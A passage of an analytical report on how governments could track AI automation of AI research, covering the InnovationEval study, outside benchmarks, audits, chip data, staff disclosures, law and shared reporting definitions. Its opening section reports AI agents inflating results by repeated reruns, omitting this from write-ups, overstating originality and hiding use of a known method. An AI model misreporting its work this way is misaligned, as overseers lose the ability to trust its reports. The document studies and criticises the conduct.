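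Neither agent came close. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar running times and counted only the part of the method allowed by the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

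Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance make a useless method look good. If such a method's scores typically vary by 1 point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

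This is also a reason for caution about the companies' own figures. A company that judged its agents' research by the agents' write-ups would have counted at least one success here that wasn't real. Epoch AI found the problem because people checked the work, and a company with thousands of agents may not have time to do that.

Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model with a partial copy of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for that name but never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still bottlenecks.

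InnovationEval replaces four of the five links, more than any company indicator does. The fifth link remains important because Epoch AI could test only the models that the companies had released. Also, once a model has trained on the paper describing a discovery, its score on that task mostly reflects memory, so Epoch AI needs a new human discovery for each generation of models.

The comparison with people is also harsher than it looks, because researchers publish the ideas that work, such as SDPO. If only one human project in ten produces a gain that large, an agent as good as a typical research team would fall short nine times out of ten. A fairer baseline would be the results of several human teams given the same task and the same 3,000 GPU-hours. The 15 percent figure is also based on only one discovery, and could be quite different for another paper.

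The InnovationEval result doesn't contradict METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. METR thought most of the gain came from people working faster with AI, whereas InnovationEval tests models working without people. Owen and Bye also say that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done. The result is good evidence that the models on sale in mid-2026 couldn't do this kind of project alone, but weak evidence about how much they helped people who could.

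### Other tests of released models

Outsiders can run fairly large experiments. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models at a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each attempt used eight H200 chips for up to eight days, or at most 1,536 GPU-hours. Prime Intellect notes that OpenAI's internal version used one H100 for less than a day, and that Anthropic's internal research test ran on ordinary processors. An outside test can therefore be more demanding than the company's own. Because this one includes several attempts by each of 18 models, it can also separate a model's ability from luck better than InnovationEval can.

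Different outside testers can make the same errors. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents two further case studies. Its co-authors include staff of the AI Security Institute, as well as Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped write the CSET workshop report on AI research automation. People who work together can bring useful experience to a test, but they are also likely to make similar assumptions about which skills matter, so a dashboard with three outside tests may have fewer than three independent ones.

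Outside evidence can also arrive late. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's benchmarking showed a new, faster trend with the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup. In November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on its index and beaten the earlier trend. The index may have been slower to show a real change because Epoch AI could test models only after their public release. If so, a government that had required outside confirmation would have lost several months.

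### Assessors inside a company

Assessors who work inside a company can avoid that delay. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which the company supplied the data and redacted much of the evidence, is the main example so far. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures, including the share of research that AI leads.

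Having several organisations do the evaluations would expose mistakes in any one group's method. It would do less about errors in the records they all read, or about the pressure on them to avoid criticism that might cost them future access. That pressure would be weaker if a contract guaranteed access for several years, whatever the findings, or if a government or an industry body chose the evaluators.

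Evidence from a public body can also depend on the companies. The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years in partnership with them. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but hopes to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. Until such standards have legal force, the institute relies on the companies' cooperation.

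### Accounts and securities filings

Todd calls revenue the hardest "benchmark" to game, because customers have to pay. An auditor checks it against contracts and payments under rules the company didn't write. By Todd's figures, the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

Todd warns that much of this apparent acceleration may come from revenue shifting towards the faster-growing company. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies start with revenues of 90 and 10 and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant.

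Revenue is also only indirectly related to research automation. It measures what customers pay for released models, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers adds nothing to it directly. Spending would be more relevant, and Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of people, which should rise as AI takes over the work. That share would also rise if the company trained larger models.

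Auditors could at least check parts of the figures that companies already publish. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding equity. An auditor could confirm the pay, but the value of the agents' use is harder to check because it depends on the price that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Counting equity would also lower the ratio, to about one if researchers received as much in shares as in other pay.

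Securities filings may be missing when governments most need them. Research & Development World quotes an interview in The Information in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a faster takeoff could make it "more advantageous" to delay a stock-market listing. A company that followed this reasoning would stay private and not publish its accounts because its research was speeding up, so the absence of a filing would itself be a weak warning sign.

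### Chips, electricity and hiring

Outsiders can collect some evidence without asking the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company has and how it uses its computing power. Epoch AI already publishes data on AI chip sales, data centres and AI companies. Fist and colleagues want the US government to track where American chips are sold, and intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring computing power.

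Data on chip purchases and electricity use have errors of their own, such as missed purchases or double counting, but those errors have little to do with benchmarks or staff optimism. However, these data measure the size of the research effort, not whether people or AI direct it. A data centre uses about as much power on an experiment that an AI agent designed as on one that a person designed.

A company's total chip use can stay almost the same even when it moves many chips from one kind of work to another. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on work with Astra, its most advanced model. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved other work onto the free chips, so the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These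 figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, so somebody watching the electricity meter would have noticed almost nothing.

Better technology could provide some of the missing detail. Fist and colleagues propose a joint government-industry programme to develop ways of verifying how AI chips are used, and to build a data centre where every claim about chip use could be checked. These methods might let outsiders confirm how a company divides its computing power without seeing its code. Installing the technology widely would take years, so it can't help with decisions in the next few months.

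Todd also watches the price of renting chips. It normally falls by about 30 percent a year, but it rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. Todd argues that if AI could do a person's job, companies would bid up the chips it runs on until the price approached the value of the work. An H100 chip at $2 an hour could run about ten AI workers, or 20 cents an hour each, whereas a typical American office worker costs about $50 an hour. Prices have a long way to rise if the argument is right. But demand for AI from ordinary businesses raises the price just as demand from AI researchers does, and so does a shortage of chips. Todd wasn't sure whether the 2026 rise was a trend or a blip.

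Hiring is just as ambiguous as evidence of research automation. A company may hire fewer people if its models replace researchers, but it may want more researchers if the models make each one more productive.

Physical and hiring data are more useful for testing rival explanations. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's acceleration. Under Cotra's rule for converting research labour into progress, hiring alone could double the pace only if the company had more than six times as many researchers as the earlier trend would have produced. An outside count based on staff profiles and job advertisements could be wrong by a third and still rule out an increase that large. Chip data could also test METR's conclusion that larger training runs did not cause the acceleration.

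The METR note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared the rates of public discoveries in several fields. People and AI systems were finding security vulnerabilities at a sharply higher rate and mathematical results at a somewhat higher one, though the rate in mathematics is harder to measure objectively. The rate of new optimisations, which are closer to AI research, had not risen dramatically. But companies have good reason to keep optimisations secret, so the lack of a dramatic rise in public ones could mean either that AI wasn't finding many or that companies weren't publishing them.

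### Disclosures by staff

Employees can reveal figures that their company has decided to withhold. A leak changes how a figure becomes public, but usually not how it was produced. If a bad benchmark made the company's internal estimate too high, an honest employee who leaks that estimate will pass on the same error.

A disclosure is much stronger evidence that a company has secretly crossed a threshold than silence is that it hasn't. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company has crossed one. If it has, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will say so, and if it hasn't, there is a 1 percent chance of a false claim. A disclosure then raises the probability of a crossing to 83 percent, but silence lowers it only to 17 percent. Stronger protection for staff would make silence better evidence, because more real crossings would be disclosed. If 60 percent were,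 silence would lower the probability to 9 percent.

Fist and colleagues point out that the July letter from more than 1,300 frontier AI employees rests on the claim that their companies are close to fully automating AI research, but gives no specific justification for it. The signatories all signed the same text, and those at the same company had probably seen the same internal results. The letter therefore shows that concern is widespread among people with inside knowledge, but it doesn't provide 1,300 separate estimates.

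Legal protection for whistleblowers mostly covers reports of danger rather than reports about statistics. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a breach of the law or a substantial danger linked to catastrophic risk. Someone who only thought the company's published speedup was too low might not qualify. Fist and colleagues want Congress to pass whistleblower protections that cover automated AI research.

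### What the law requires now

None of the three main sets of rules requires a company to publish how much of its research is done by AI. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the early transparency laws do not focus on such indicators.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could cover models that do AI research inside the company, but a company can truthfully report that catastrophic risk is low without saying how fast its research is going. The summaries also aren't automatically public.

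Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider when looking for risks. What a model can do may differ from what it actually does at the company, and the code produces a report on each model rather than a regular series of figures.

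In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Fist and colleagues write that people can use this early access to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers get the models. It also lets government testers replace most of the same links that an outside benchmark replaces, up to a month earlier. It does not help with models that a company never intends to release.

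The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after its letter, discusses what evidence would help governments and the public track AI research automation. The institute's main concern about speed is that capabilities could advance faster than people can measure them, assess the risks, and develop and test protections. It also warns that the more of the research AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. It says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

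Those concerns call for two kinds of evidence. To find out whether testing is keeping up, a government needs to know when a company's staff start using a new model and when its safety tests are finished. It also needs to know which decisions people still make, so that it can tell how far AI shapes its successors. A benchmark score provides neither kind of evidence, and the three sets of rules provide only some of it.

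OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. It said it would keep publishing figures without such a rule, while protecting security and proprietary information. Fist and colleagues are more cautious about legal requirements: they ask companies and industry bodies to share information on automation trends, but propose legislation for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the specifications of how models should behave. Under that plan, reporting the indicators could remain voluntary.

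### Objections to compulsory reporting

A legal duty to report would mainly stop companies from publishing a figure in a good quarter and dropping it in a bad one. Companies would still run the systems and usually do the scoring, so if the law required success rates from an AI grader, the reported rates would include the grader's mistakes.

One objection to publishing the figures is that they contain trade secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. They consider this promising for reporting AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert research, how computing power is divided, and the share of spending that goes to computing.

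With so few companies in the industry, combined figures can hide the company that matters most. If AI leads 60 percent of the research at one company and 10 percent at each of three others, the plain average is 22.5 percent. Governments would therefore need to see the separate figures, even if the public didn't. Combined figures also may not protect secrets well, because each company can subtract its own figure to learn the average of its rivals, or the exact figure if it has only one rival reporting.

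Detailed reports could also help rivals catch up by showing which research tasks AI does well, and so where to invest. A single percentage would reveal much less, though news that one company had doubled its pace might still push others to hurry. Publishing the details six months late would make them less useful to rivals, but also almost useless as a warning when progress is fast.

A third worry is that a legal definition would soon be out of date. Lawmakers in early 2025 might well have chosen the share of code that AI writes as their measure. By May 2026 that share had passed 80 percent at Anthropic, so it could rise by less than 20 percentage points, however much more research AI took over. OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements are preliminary and that its researchers' tools are changing quickly. A regulator could update the definition every year and require companies to report the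 old and new measures together for a time, so that figures can still be compared across years.

The hardest objection to assess is that compulsion would make companies less candid. Anthropic described its uncertainty more fully in its private risk report to METR than in its public one. If staff knew a regulator could demand every internal estimate, they might write down fewer or have lawyers soften the wording. Outsiders would then get a complete set of official figures but lose the informal conversations that help them interpret those figures. A law could reduce this risk by protecting good-faith estimates. There is little direct evidence on how large the effect would be, and informal sharing is now patchy enough that governments may not have much to lose.

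### When several companies use one definition

The companies' current figures are hard to compare. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* puts two side by side. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, while OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed tasks that would take staff days. Both statements suggest a lot of automation, but they don't show which company is further ahead.

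Epoch AI's list of research tasks could be a common standard, and OpenAI has already used it to sort its agents' work. If every company used the same list and rules, differences in definition would no longer affect comparisons between them. But a flaw in the shared definition, such as counting routine checks as research, would make every company's figure wrong in the same direction.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose four companies each report a figure with two errors, one from the definition and one from everything else. Each error has a variance of 0.5, and the errors are independent unless companies share a definition.

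| How companies define the figure | Mean squared error of the gap between two companies | Mean squared error of the four-company average |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own definition, chosen without regard to the result | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Each picks the most flattering of four definitions | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| All use one required definition | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| All use two required definitions and average the results | 1.0 | 0.38 |

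Requiring one definition makes the estimated gap between two companies more accurate, because their shared error cancels. It makes the average less accurate than in the first row, because the four companies' errors no longer differ and so can't partly offset each other. The second row is probably closer to how companies choose their figures today, and compared with that row, a single definition improves both estimates.

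Requiring two standard measures would be better still, provided they fail in different ways. A regulator might ask every company for the share of its research tasks that AI leads and for its results on a fixed set of projects that outsiders choose and score. Companies could learn to do well on either measure, particularly if a legal threshold depended on it, but distorting both in the same direction would be harder.
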